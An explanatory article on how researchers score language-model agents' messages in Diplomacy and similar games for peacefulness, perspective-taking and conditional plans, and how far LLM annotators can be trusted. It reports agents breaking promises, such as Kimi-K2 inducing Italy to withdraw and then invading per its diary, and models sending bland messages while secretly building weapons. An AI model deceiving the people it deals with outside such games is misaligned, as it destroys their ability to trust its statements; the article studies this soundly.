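# Sociability of language-model agents in multi-agent games: peace and conflict messaging, perspective-taking and conditional plans

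## What is an agent's sociability, and why study it in games?

A language-model agent is a language model that repeatedly receives a description of a situation and chooses what to say and do each time. Researchers have had these agents play negotiation games against one another. They study the players' messages to see whether an agent urges peace or stirs up conflict, whether it acknowledges what another player wants, and whether it makes conditional offers and threats ("if you do this, I will do that"). Sociability is a convenient label for these three tendencies together. It is not an established scale and has no agreed single score.

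Much of the work uses Diplomacy, a seven-player board game in which all the players negotiate before they move. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), by Yao, Wang and colleagues, uses all three measures. It is a collection of planning problems and games for testing language models.

### How an agent plays

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as models embedded in a larger system that supplies memory, planning and a way of acting, and argues that behaviour comes from the model and this system together. In a board game, the system is a program that keeps track of the board, describes it to the model in text and carries out the action the model outputs.

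In the program that Yao and colleagues built, the model receives the current position, the relevant history and a list of legal moves. For Diplomacy it also receives other players' messages. Their sample turn opens with three rounds of negotiation. In each round the model is prompted to review the last messages, rate its trust in each rival as low, medium or high, write a negotiation strategy, and draft messages to particular players or to the whole table. Then the model picks a move for each of its pieces. If it proposes an illegal move, it can retry up to ten times before it forfeits the game.

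*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar program that lets ordinary chat models play without special training. It adds a private diary, where the model summarises its agreements after the talks end and notes whether it intends to keep them.

### Games in which interests partly agree

Chess is purely competitive because one player's win is the other's loss. The card game Hanabi is purely cooperative because all the players share one score. Yao and colleagues define a game as competitive when the sets of outcomes that two players are aiming for share no outcomes, and cooperative when the sets are identical. In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly clash.

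Diplomacy is a mixed game, although it looks competitive under a strict reading of that definition because at most one player can win outright. The game's inventor, Allan Calhamer, explained in *Introduction to Diplomacy* (1975) that each player must defeat all the others to win but does better by cooperating with some of them from time to time. Two powers that attack a third together will usually beat it. The survivors can also agree to stop and share a draw, an outcome that several of them can want at once.

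All this depends on having at least three players. Two players with strictly opposed interests have very little to negotiate about, because any deal that helps one hurts the other. With a third player, two can make a deal that helps them both and hurts the third. Calhamer thought negotiators normally try to make this kind of deal, advancing both their countries to the detriment of whoever is outside the agreement.

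So a message in these games can be friendly to one player and hostile to another, as when a player tells Italy, "I will help you attack Austria now." Even a sincere peace pact can harm a third player. Calhamer recommended that Germany and Russia agree to keep their units out of a strip of provinces along their border, and one advantage he listed was that each would be freer to act on its other frontiers. Austria lies on one of those frontiers, so the pact might make it less safe.

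A sample turn from Yao and colleagues shows a model making this connection while playing both Russia and Turkey. As Russia, it offered Germany a demilitarised zone around the Baltic. As Turkey, it wrote to Russia that if Germany granted security in the north, "focusing on Austria might be more profitable for both of us". Taken alone, the Baltic offer is very peaceful, but it would also free Russia's armies to attack Austria.

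### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, each player runs one of the Great Powers of Europe in the years before the First World War. Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008) marks 34 provinces as supply centres. A power can keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls, so losing a centre means losing a unit. The first power to hold 18 centres wins.

Each turn begins with talk. Players can go off in pairs, keep their conversations secret, spread rumours and sign documents, but nothing they say or sign is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order, or move instruction, for each of their units. All the players reveal their orders at the same moment, so nobody can check that an ally has kept a promise before committing their own units.

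A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province, or support another unit. Fleets can also carry armies across water. All units are equally strong and only one can occupy a province, so a lone attacker never dislodges a lone defender. A supporting unit can break the tie by staying where it is and adding its strength to another unit's attack or defence.

The rulebook's simplest example has a French army in Marseilles attacking a German army in Burgundy while a second French army, in Gascony, supports the attack. The attack has strength 2 and the defence has strength 1, so the German army has to retreat. If a German army in Munich had supported Burgundy, the strengths would have been 2 against 2 and neither army would have moved. If an enemy unit in Spain had attacked Gascony, it would have cut the French support, making the strengths 1 against 1, and the attack on Burgundy would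 again have failed.

Players can support units that belong to other players, so an attack can depend on another player's promise. Suppose France has no army in Gascony but England has one in Belgium, which also borders Burgundy, and England promises to support the French attack there. France wins by 2 to 1 if England keeps the promise. If England orders its army to do something else, the attack ends in a standoff, and France finds out when the orders are read aloud. The support order must also match the move exactly, so an ally who gets it wrong gives no more help than one who lied.

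### Cheap talk

Game theorists use the term cheap talk for messages that don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. Everything players say in Diplomacy is cheap talk. One of Wizards of the Coast's diagrams for the game includes a lie. Russia tells Germany that it will move out of Prussia, so Germany orders an army into Prussia and a fleet into the space the army would vacate. Russia stays put, and neither German unit can move.

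Calhamer argued that players listen to offers of alliance because the other side might keep them, and because a player who makes no alliances looks suspicious and invites a pre-emptive attack. He also noticed that some agreements hold up better than others. If two powers agree to stay out of provinces that contain no supply centres, the agreement is still not binding, but breaking it captures nothing on the first move and gives the victim time to respond.

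Experimenters sometimes warn the models that the other side may not follow through on what it says. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), agents that represent nations receive this warning in their instructions and exchange messages of eight or nine words before they choose.

Diplomacy with messages is called full-press, and the silent version is called no-press or "gunboat" Diplomacy. Players can still communicate in the silent version through their moves. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts what the expert player Markus Zijlstra learned from Diplodocus, a program that plays the silent game. Diplodocus repeatedly played Germany, traditionally a land power, as a naval one. Zijlstra still avoids the full opening, because it means "going all in on that alliance". A player who builds fleets where armies would be safer gives up some safety to show an intention, which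 players cannot do by sending a message.

### What a game leaves on record

Games suit this research because they record both what players say and what they do. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) makes this case with Among Us, a game of hidden saboteurs, where researchers can compare speech, visible actions and the final result in one dataset. Few real negotiations leave such a complete record. The drawback is that games allow behavior that people would condemn elsewhere. The rules of Diplomacy permit lying, so breaking a promise in the game is weaker evidence of bad character than breaking a promise to a customer.

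Language-model agents also leave a record of their private reasoning (a stated strategy or a diary), which human players rarely do. Researchers can study this reasoning alongside the agents' messages and orders, and the three may not agree.

Duffy and colleagues describe a game in which the model Kimi-K2 played France against a weaker model playing Italy. In autumn 1906 of the game's calendar, Kimi-K2 told Italy to pull back two armies. If Italy complied, France would move an army to Tuscany and discuss a demilitarised zone in the Alps. If not, the French armies would turn south. Italy complied in full. In spring 1908, Kimi-K2 wrote in its diary that the army in Tuscany was now well placed to threaten Italy and proposed sending it to Rome. Its orders then launched the invasion. The diary and orders match each other but contradict the 1906 message. The diary entry was written a year and a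 half after the offer, so it doesn't show whether Kimi-K2 was lying in 1906 or made the deal sincerely and dropped it when it saw a better opportunity.

Other mismatches look more like confusion than betrayal. In an opening turn that Yao and colleagues reproduce, Austria suggests to Germany that they coordinate, Germany asks Austria to support its army's move from Berlin to Silesia, and Austria agrees. Germany then leaves the Berlin army where it is and sends another army towards France, and Austria orders no support for anyone. Austria had no unit bordering Silesia that turn, so the rules didn't allow it to give the support it had promised. The most likely explanation, at least on the Austrian side, is that the model didn't check the map. Someone could read the exchange as an alliance from the messages alone, or as a double betrayal after comparing them with the orders.

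The same problem of interpretation comes up with newer models. *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game, matches each message with what its sender did in the same half-turn, and found players sending bland messages about their economy while building a strategic weapon. The paper is cautious about calling this a plan to deceive, because messages were optional and a model that didn't mention its weapon may simply have left the message out.

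There is also some reason to doubt how much the messages reveal about the moves. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested whether reading the negotiations helps a model predict Diplomacy orders, and found little improvement. OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol did predict better with the messages than without them, but it also improved when their text was blanked out, so the wording is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

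### Ability and disposition

Zhang and colleagues distinguish what models can do from what agents do in practice. For sociability, this is the difference between an ability and a disposition. For example, working out that Germany is afraid of Russia takes ability, while preferring to calm Germany down, when frightening it further would also work, shows a disposition.

An agent in a mixed-motive game can easily have social skill without goodwill, or the reverse. People tend to confuse the two because in everyday speech a "socially intelligent" person is usually a pleasant one. Calhamer advised negotiators to imagine themselves playing the other person's country and work out which offers they would welcome. This advice is as useful to someone setting a trap as it is to an honest ally. An agent could read its rivals very well and use the knowledge to ruin them. Another could want peace with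 everybody but be very bad at arranging it, like the Austria that promised impossible support.

Message counts mostly measure disposition, and only the disposition that an agent shows under particular instructions against particular opponents. If a model never makes a conditional offer, the count is zero whether the model is unable to construct one or sees no use for one.

### The three tendencies

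The first tendency is towards peace or conflict. Yao and colleagues give "Let's sign a pact of non-aggression" as an example of a message that promotes peace, and an offer to help attack Austria as one that provokes conflict.

Perspective-taking means explicitly acknowledging another player's viewpoint or needs, as in "I understand you're concerned about Italy in the Mediterranean". Writing such a sentence does not prove that an agent has theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend.

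A conditional plan ties one player's action to another's, as in "If you move to Tyrolia, I'll support you into Vienna". Vienna is an Austrian supply centre, so this message is also a proposal for war. Kimi-K2's ultimatum to Italy was also conditional, and it combined an offer of peace with a threat of invasion.

That overlap is one reason to keep the three separate. Adding them into one score would mean deciding whether an agent that makes careful, conditional threats is more sociable than one that sends vague good wishes, and the game provides no basis for that decision. Researchers who study Diplomacy don't all measure the same things. Duffy and colleagues used a sentiment classifier to score how aggressive the messages sounded and tracked how many promises the agents broke. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) sorts what players say by negotiating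 tactic. The same agent could be rated friendly on one of these measures and ruthless on another, and both ratings could be correct.

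## How are messages scored, and can the labels be trusted?

A long game of Diplomacy produces more messages than most researchers could label by hand, so Yao and colleagues use an LLM annotator, a large language model (LLM) that labels what other models have written. A score for peacefulness or perspective-taking is a count of the annotator's answers, so any mistakes in those answers affect the score. The score also depends on what the researchers told the players to write.

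### From a game to a set of labels

Six models took part: OpenAI's o1, o1-preview, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and DeepSeek-R1. One model played two of the seven powers. Play could last up to 20 game years, with two turns a year and three rounds of negotiation before each turn, for at most 120 rounds of negotiation. The players sent 1,864 messages.

When play ended, the researchers collected and cleaned the messages and put them to the annotator. In the example they print, the request contains one message, the name of its recipient, and the private strategy that the sender wrote in the same round. The annotator answers five questions at once:

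- Does the message fit the sender's strategy?
- If it makes proposals, does each one benefit both sides or mainly the sender?
- Does it promote peace or provoke conflict?
- Does it explicitly acknowledge or summarise another power's viewpoint or needs?
- Does it use conditional thinking, such as an if-then format?

A separate request covers the sixth measure, whether the recipient accepted the proposals, and includes the replies and the orders.

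In the example, Austria's first message to Germany reads, "I propose we coordinate our moves to ensure peace between our nations", and asks whether Germany could secure the northern front while Austria focuses on the south. The annotator decides that the message fits Austria's strategy, makes a proposal that benefits both sides and promotes peace. It finds no perspective-taking and no conditional plan.

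The last two answers are easy to follow. Austria doesn't mention anything Germany wants or fears. It suggests dividing up the work, but it doesn't make its own part depend on Germany's. "I know Russia worries you" would have counted as perspective-taking, and "If you hold the north, I'll stay out of Tyrolia" as a conditional plan.

The peace label is more debatable, because focusing on the south could mean defending against Italy or attacking somebody there. Yao and colleagues' example of a conflict message, the offer to help attack Austria, differs mainly in that it names a victim. A player could probably avoid the conflict label by proposing the same cooperation without naming a target.

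The annotator needs the private strategy only for its first answer, but it also sees the strategy when giving the other four. A strategy that often mentions alliances might make it more likely to label an ambiguous message "peace". The example request doesn't include the board or the earlier messages, so if a player writes "I understand you're concerned about Italy", the annotator can see that the sentence mentions a concern but can't check whether the recipient has it.

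### From labels to scores

The three central scores are simple fractions:

Peace-to-conflict ratio = peace messages ÷ conflict messages

Perspective-taking rate = messages that acknowledge another player's viewpoint or needs ÷ all messages

Conditional-plan rate = negotiation rounds with an if-then statement ÷ all negotiation rounds

The two rates run from 0 to 1, but the ratio has no upper limit, which makes it harder to read. A ratio of r means that peace messages make up r/(1+r) of the messages given either label. A ratio of 1 is a share of 50%, 3 is 75%, and 9 is 90%.

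When the ratio of peaceful to hostile messages is high, changing a few labels can change it a lot. Suppose a model sends 300 messages, about a sixth of the total, and the annotator labels 271 peaceful and 29 hostile. The ratio is 9.3, close to the 9.26 that Yao and colleagues report for o1. If a second annotator moved ten messages from peace to conflict, the counts would be 261 and 39, and the ratio would drop to 6.7. The share of peaceful messages would fall only from 90% to 87%.

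Even if every label were right, the share of peaceful messages would be uncertain, because another game would produce different messages. For 271 peaceful messages out of 300, the usual 95% margin of error puts the share between about 87% and 94%, or from 6.7 to nearly 15 peaceful messages for each one that isn't. This calculation treats messages as independent, but messages from the same game aren't, so the true range is wider.

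The measure of who benefits from proposals is also a ratio, and it is even more sensitive to individual labels. GPT-4-turbo scores 166.0, which probably means 166 proposals for mutual benefit and one that was one-sided. Relabelling one of the 166 as one-sided would then cut the score to 82.5 (165 to 2). Shares would be better for comparing models on either measure.

### What the players' instructions ask for

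All six models negotiated under the same instructions, parts of which come very close to what the annotator later counts.

Before drafting messages, each player has to assess the other powers' intentions and whether they might be truthful or deceptive. It then looks for openings for "alliances, betrayals, or beneficial deals" and restates its ultimate objective, which the prompt describes as gaining supply centres and dominating the map. Its options for the round include proposing alliances, coordinating attacks and spreading disinformation. Finally, it has to specify "regions, proposed moves, or conditions for cooperation" in its messages.

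That last phrase is nearly a request for conditional plans, so a high conditional-plan rate may partly reflect how closely a model follows instructions. The instruction to assess intentions probably affects the perspective-taking rate less, because the model makes that assessment in its private reasoning and can do it well without including any of it in the message.

The prompt also contains sample messages to show the output format. One reads "I propose a mutual ceasefire this turn", and another proposes coordinating against Austria. In Yao and colleagues' example turn, France tells all the other players, "I suggest a mutual ceasefire this turn". This one match doesn't prove that the model copied the sample, because a ceasefire is an obvious thing to suggest. But if players often borrowed the sample wording, some of their peacefulness came from the sample messages.

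The prompt for choosing moves is much more aggressive than the one for writing messages. It sets the goal as "absolute domination" and includes the commands "crush your opposition" and "strike hard, strike fast". Some of any gap between peaceful messages and hostile moves may therefore come from the experimenters' prompts.

Every model had the same prompts, so the prompts alone can't explain why one model scored higher than another, although models may differ in how readily they follow them. The absolute scores are harder to interpret because different prompts might have produced different scores.

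Yao and colleagues name their fixed prompt templates as a primary limitation. They tested different versions of the prompt, but only for their effect on moves, with negotiation switched off. With the full prompt, GPT-4o won as France against six passive powers in 16 game years. Without the guide to step-by-step reasoning, it failed to win and had only 17 centres after 20 years. When the researchers also removed a set of factual checks about the board, it ended with 15. Changing the negotiation prompt could plausibly affect the messages as much.

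### Where the paper's accounts differ

Yao and colleagues define a third label, neutral, for messages that don't clearly push toward peace or conflict, such as purely factual statements. But the annotation prompt they print allows only peace or conflict, so a message like "My fleet is in Norway" must be labeled one or the other.

This could change the ratio a lot, even if the player's behaviour stays the same. For example, a player might send 100 peaceful messages, 20 hostile ones and 180 purely factual ones. With a neutral label, the factual messages are excluded and the ratio is 5. If the annotator has to label every message as peaceful or hostile, and labels 90% of the factual ones as peaceful, the ratio is 6.9. If it splits them evenly, the ratio is 1.7.

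Adding the missing option to the prompt might not be enough, because LLM annotators can use a middle category less often than people do. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people and two LLM judges compared pairs of dialogues and could rate the two as about the same. People chose that option in 22% of their ratings, GPT-5-mini in 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 in 0.6%. Calling a tie is a different task from labelling a message neutral, but both require a model to choose the middle option.

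The paper is also inconsistent about which model annotated the messages. It names Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the main text, in the comparison with human labels and above the printed example, but o1 in one appendix. If o1 was the annotator, it graded its own messages, and it has the highest peace ratio of the six models. Claude is more likely, since the paper names it in three places and the mention of o1 could easily be left over from an earlier draft.

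The unit of counting also varies. The written definition makes the conditional-plan rate a share of rounds, but the annotation prompt has a model judge one message at a time. If a model puts an if-then statement in one message out of ten, its rate per message is 10%, but its rate per round depends on how many messages it sends in each round. If each message has an independent chance p of containing a conditional, a round of m messages has a 1 − (1 − p)^m chance of containing at least one. With p at 10%, that is 19% for two messages and 41% for five. Counting by round would therefore give a talkative model a higher rate than a quiet one that uses conditionals in the same share of its messages. The annotation prompt suggests that the published rates are per message, but the paper isn't clear on this.

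Finally, the results table has a heading for a four-agent setting, but according to the text, the negotiation scores in its right half come from play among six agents. The heading most likely applies only to the left half, which reports orders and supply centres from games among four models. If so, a reader can't treat a model's peace ratio and the supply centres in the same row as results from the same game.

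### Checking the annotator against people

Members of the research team labelled a sample of the messages, which they describe as 5% of all negotiation messages, and compared their labels with the annotator's.

| Measure | Agreement between people and annotator | Count that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with stated strategy | 98.51% | 66 of 67 |
| Mutual or one-sided benefit | 97.01% | 65 of 67 |
| Peace or conflict | 100% | 67 of 67 |
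| Perspective-taking | 91.04% | 61 of 67 |
| Conditional plans | 97.01% | 65 of 67 |
| Acceptance of proposals | 95.31% | 61 of 64 |

The counts in the last column are an inference from the percentages. Five per cent of 1,864 messages would be 93, but no whole number out of 93 gives 91.04%. The smallest sample that fits the first five rows is 67. (The text also gives the lowest agreement as 91.67%, which doesn't match the table.)

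Perfect agreement on peace or conflict is encouraging, but 67 messages are too few to rule out a modest error rate. If the annotator disagreed with people on 4.4% of all messages, a sample of 67 would still show no disagreements about one time in twenty. In a set of 300 messages, 4.4% is about 13 messages, and switching the labels of just ten lowered the ratio from 9.3 to 6.7.

Agreement is also easier when there are only two labels to choose from. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each turn of a conversation. On the turns where all five agreed, an LLM judge's agreement with them was 0.93 when it answered yes or no and 0.63 when it used a graded scale.

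*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) found something similar with labels for how an AI responds when a user disagrees with it. One label had four possible outcomes for the AI's original claim. On cases where two human experts agreed, the LLM judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four outcomes into "kept" and "dropped" raised this to 85.2% by removing the hardest distinctions. Forcing every Diplomacy message into peace or conflict may raise agreement in the same way, but it also means treating a factual remark as friendly or hostile.

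### Agreement by chance

Percent agreement can also be misleading when a label is rare. GPT-4o's conditional-plan rate is only 0.04. Suppose two annotators each mark four of 100 messages as conditional, with only one message in common. They agree on 94% of the messages, because neither marked 93 of them, but they agree on only one of the seven that either marked.

Cohen's kappa is a common correction for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement that two people would reach by assigning labels at random at the same rates, p_e:

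κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

Two annotators who each mark 4% of messages at random would both mark a message 0.04 × 0.04 of the time and both leave it unmarked 0.96 × 0.96 of the time. Adding these gives the agreement expected by chance, p_e, of 0.923. With observed agreement of 0.94, kappa is (0.94 − 0.923) ÷ (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement.

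This happens with real labels too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had three political scientists classify texts for 14 concepts. They used Krippendorff's alpha, a similar correction that works for more than two annotators. Pairs of coders agreed 90% of the time on whether a text dealt with commercial issues, yet alpha was only 0.37. They agreed 98.7% of the time on negative campaigning, and alpha was 0.87.

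Kappa can be very low even when annotators agree on nearly everything, so *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports an adjusted version alongside it. With two labels, the adjusted version is twice the observed agreement minus one, which gives 0.88 for the 100 messages above.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* uses another alternative to kappa, Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. If π is the average share of messages that the annotators mark, chance agreement with two possible labels is 2π(1 − π). This is small when one label is rare, so AC1 stays high. For the same 100 messages, AC1 is about 0.94.

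The same set of labels can therefore score 0.22, 0.88 or 0.94, depending on the statistic. AC1 is reasonable for measuring whether annotators usually agree about a message. But estimating how often a model makes conditional offers requires an annotator that can find them. Two annotators who agree on only one in seven of the messages that either marked as an offer aren't finding them reliably, and the low kappa reflects this problem better than AC1 does.

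Yao and colleagues' labels have higher kappa values than this example might suggest. If their sample had the same average rates as the published scores, their figures correspond to a kappa of roughly 0.8 for perspective-taking and 0.9 for conditional plans, which are both good. For peace or conflict, kappa is 1, as long as both labels appeared in the sample.

These figures pool six models, so a sample of 67 contains about 11 messages per model. Eleven messages from GPT-4o would on average include less than one conditional plan, so the check hardly tests whether the annotator recognises that model's conditional plans. False alarms also matter. If the annotator wrongly marked three in every hundred ordinary messages, a model that never made a conditional plan would score 0.03, which is GPT-4-turbo's published rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate of 0.51 is far too high for errors of this size to explain,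 but the gap between GPT-4-turbo's 0.03 and Claude 3.5 Haiku's 0.07 could easily be noise.

### Labelling messages that people wrote

Yao and colleagues compared people with a model, so their result doesn't show how often two people would agree. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* measured agreement between people on messages from human games. Three of its authors, acting as experts, labelled 128 messages for eight tactics, including apologising, giving reasons and building rapport. Their average agreement, measured by AC1, was 0.678. The paper describes this as substantial, but in one of its charts substantial agreement starts at 0.80 and moderate agreement at 0.61.

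The researchers then tried three small models, each with about 8 billion parameters, as annotators, and gave each one four kinds of prompt: a bare request to judge the tactics, the request with one example of each tactic, full instructions with definitions and decision rules, and the instructions and examples together. The bare request did badly. Instructions consistently improved agreement with the experts, and examples produced the largest gains. Qwen3-8B with both instructions and examples was the best annotator. Crowd workers hired online agreed with the experts less than the models did, and their agreement was below the threshold for moderate.

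Yao and colleagues' annotation prompt is closer to the bare request, with a short question and a few words of explanation for each label, and no worked examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is much stronger than any of the three models and probably needs less help, but clearer rules would have been easy to add.

Some tactics were much easier to label than others. Agreement was high for apologies and compliments, middling for rapport and reasoning, and lowest for sharing personal thoughts. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports a similar pattern. Two human experts reached a kappa of 0.91 on whether an AI explicitly apologised, compared with 0.58 across all the labels. People usually apologise in set words, and conditional plans often contain the word "if", but there are many different ways to acknowledge what someone else wants. That may be why the annotator did better on conditional plans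 than on perspective-taking when Yao and colleagues checked it.

Messages written by people may also be harder to label than those written by 2025 models. Human players in the negotiation-tactics study joked, teased, hedged and went back to old agreements, while the models wrote more formulaically and assertively. An annotator that labels "I propose a mutual ceasefire" correctly could still misread sarcasm. The high agreement in Yao and colleagues' check might not hold for games with human players, or with models that write more like them.

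### How newer annotators compare with people

Nakamura and colleagues gave 13 LLMs, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the same texts and instructions as their three human coders. Every model except the oldest agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. On the seven concepts where the coders agreed more, their alpha averaged 0.61, and these models' alpha with them ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. On the other seven, the coders averaged 0.28 and the models ranged from 0.29 to 0.44.

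The models and the people also struggled with the same texts. On the concepts that people found easier, the models matched a human coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% of the time when they didn't. A disagreement between a person and a model is often a sign that the text or the rule is unclear, not necessarily that the model made a mistake.

Better rules can fix part of this. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of the hardest concepts, adding clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Human agreement rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also improved, though two small ones got worse, perhaps because they couldn't handle the longer instructions. A similar rulebook for Diplomacy would have to settle whether "I'll focus on the south" is peaceful, and whether a pact with one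 neighbour counts as peaceful if it frees an army to attack another.

These were political texts, and the coders had no training or practice on the task, so a trained team might do better. Studies of dialogue find similar agreement, but it varies with the sample. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) tested LLM judges on maths tutoring conversations. GPT-5-mini matched the majority view of three people on 97% of clear cases (kappa 0.85) and 90% of borderline cases (kappa 0.74). Most Diplomacy messages are probably clear cases, so a small random sample will contain few of the borderline messages that would reveal an annotator's weaknesses. Researchers could check those separately.

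They could also run two different LLM annotators and check where the two disagree, as Nakamura and colleagues recommend. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that the labels are right. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.1 and GLM-5.2 labelled the types of statement in persuasive texts and reached a kappa of 0.75 with each other, while two people who labelled a sample of the same material reached 0.45. The models may have applied the rules more consistently than the people, or they may share tendencies and mistakes, and adding more models wouldn't show which explanation is right.

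Some messages will stay ambiguous under any rules, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting results as a range. The researcher calculates the result twice, once with all the ambiguous messages in one category and once with all of them in the other. Suppose 240 of a model's 300 messages are clearly peaceful, 20 are clearly hostile and 40 could go either way. Its share of peaceful messages is then between 80% and 93%, and its peace-to-conflict ratio is between 4 and 14. If a second model's range overlaps with that one, the researcher can't tell from these messages which model is more peaceful.

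## Which models talk peace and which provoke conflict?

In the game that Yao and colleagues annotated, o1 sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one, while Claude 3.5 Haiku sent slightly more hostile messages than peaceful ones.

| Model | Peace-to-conflict ratio | Share of peaceful messages |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 9.26 | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 3.16 | 76% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.76 | 73% |
| o1-preview | 2.04 | 67% |
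| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.95 | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.83 | 45% |

Yao and colleagues conclude that o1 strongly prefers peaceful approaches, while DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku tend to provoke conflict. That's a little harsh on the bottom two, since nearly half of their messages were peaceful and nobody can win Diplomacy without a war. Winning takes 18 of the 34 supply centres, and only 12 start out neutral, so even Russia, which begins with four, would have just 16 after taking all of them.

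Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-R1 have almost the same peace score, but by the annotator's count, Haiku made 43 mutually beneficial proposals for each one-sided one, while DeepSeek-R1 made only 5.6. Much of Haiku's hostile talk may therefore have been invitations to join an attack on somebody else, which would benefit the partner, rather than threats. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have bargained harder.

### What one game can show

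All of these figures appear to come from a single game, so it's impossible to separate a model's style from the effect of the country it played. Yao and colleagues list which model played which country for their games with two to five agents, but not for this one.

The countries differ a lot in how exposed they are. An Italian army in Venice starts next to an Austrian fleet in Trieste, so those two players have to discuss war or peace from the first turn. England starts behind the sea and Turkey in a corner, so both are less exposed. If o1 played England and Claude 3.5 Haiku played Austria, geography could explain some of the 45-point gap between them.

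A model's messages also depend on how its neighbours play. If a neighbour attacks in the first year, the model has good reason to ask other players for help against that neighbour, and an annotator could fairly label those requests as conflict. With a more peaceful neighbour, the same model might have spent the game proposing non-aggression pacts.

One model played two powers, so it could send messages to itself. In the sample turn, for example, it plays both Russia and Turkey, and Turkey writes to Russia about attacking Austria. The researchers cleaned the messages before annotating them and may have removed ones like this. If they didn't, the model's score includes messages it sent to itself.

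OpenAI released o1-preview as an early version of o1, but its share of peaceful messages was 67%, compared with 90% for o1. Further training may have made o1 more peaceful, or o1 may have played a safer country.

Yao and colleagues give no margins of error. If each model sent about 300 messages, the 95% margin would be 5 or 6 percentage points for every model except o1, whose margin would be smaller. o1 would then be clearly ahead, GPT-4-turbo would be too close to GPT-4o and o1-preview to rank against either, and DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku would be effectively tied. This margin covers only chance variation in messages within the same game, with the same countries and neighbours, so another game could produce a different order.

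More games would strengthen the ranking much more than more messages would. If the models moved round one seat after each game, seven games would let each model play every country. Until someone does that, the ranking is good evidence of which models talked peace in one game, but weak evidence of how they generally behave. The models all date from 2024 or early 2025.

### Hostile tone and hostile proposals

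Duffy and colleagues avoided several of these problems by keeping the country and the opponents fixed. The tested model always played France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a fairly weak open model. They ran 20 games per model, up to the game year 1925, with three rounds of negotiation each turn. They scored the tested model's messages for aggression with a small, ready-made emotion classifier and plotted the average over the course of the game.

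Qwen3 became more aggressive as the game went on. Kimi-K2 started high and levelled off around the middle. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Mistral-Small stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Success in the game may make models sound more aggressive, but it doesn't fully explain the differences between them. As most models gained supply centres, they came to regard the other powers as enemies, and for three of the four models aggression rose as relationships got worse. Gemini-2.5-Flash stayed calm even though its overall game score in the paper was almost as high as Kimi-K2's (39.5 against 40.6), while Qwen3 escalated with a lower score (35.4).

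These results only describe how each model talks to weak opponents when playing France. Kimi-K2 became much more restrained when it faced stronger ones.

A tone classifier also measures something different from a peace or conflict label. Suppose one player writes, "It would be a pleasure to help your army into Vienna this spring." The tone is warm, so the classifier should give it a low aggression score, but an annotator who labels what each message proposes would call it conflict, because it proposes an invasion of Austria. Another player writes, "I'm sick of your lies and sick of this war. Pull back from Trieste and let's end it." That message sounds furious, but the annotator would call it peace, because it asks for a truce.

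Duffy and colleagues' data suggest this happens in practice. In a separate analysis of eight games per model, they sorted France's promises by type, including promises to join an attack.

| Model | Aggression in messages | Share of promises that were to join an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | Starts high, levels off | 47.9% |
| Qwen3 | Rises during the game | 25.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Below 0.2 throughout | 25.2% |
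| Mistral-Small | Below 0.2 throughout | 5.4% |

Gemini-2.5-Flash promised to join attacks about as often as Qwen3 did, but its messages were much calmer in tone. They were about as calm as those from Mistral-Small, which hardly ever made such promises. These promises are a better guide than tone to which models provoke wars. Tone is still worth measuring, because an insulting message can damage an alliance even when its proposal is reasonable.

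Yao and colleagues annotated messages from six models, but none of them was among the four with tone scores, so the scores don't show whether o1 also sounded friendly or Claude 3.5 Haiku also sounded hostile.

### Do models have stable fingerprints?

Duffy and colleagues call these patterns "strategic fingerprints", a term from Payne and Alloui-Cros's *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025). It means that each model has its own recognisable way of playing. If that's right, a ranking from one game might help predict the ranking in another.

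Payne and Alloui-Cros used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. After each round, the match ends with a fixed probability that the players know. The players can't send messages.

The researchers ran seven tournaments, most of which mixed language models with ten simple programmed strategies, and collected nearly 32,000 decisions from the models. A model's fingerprint consists of four numbers: how often it cooperates after each of the four possible results of the previous round. These are the fingerprints from the one tournament that included three companies' models:

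| Previous round | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3 Haiku | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 99.6% | 98.7% | 99.2% |
| Only the opponent defected | 47.3% | 62.6% | 9.1% |
| Only the model defected | 32.3% | 64.7% | 15.9% |
| Both defected | 16.3% | 39.7% | 15.1% |

The three models are indistinguishable until somebody defects. Claude 3 Haiku usually forgives a betrayal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost never does.

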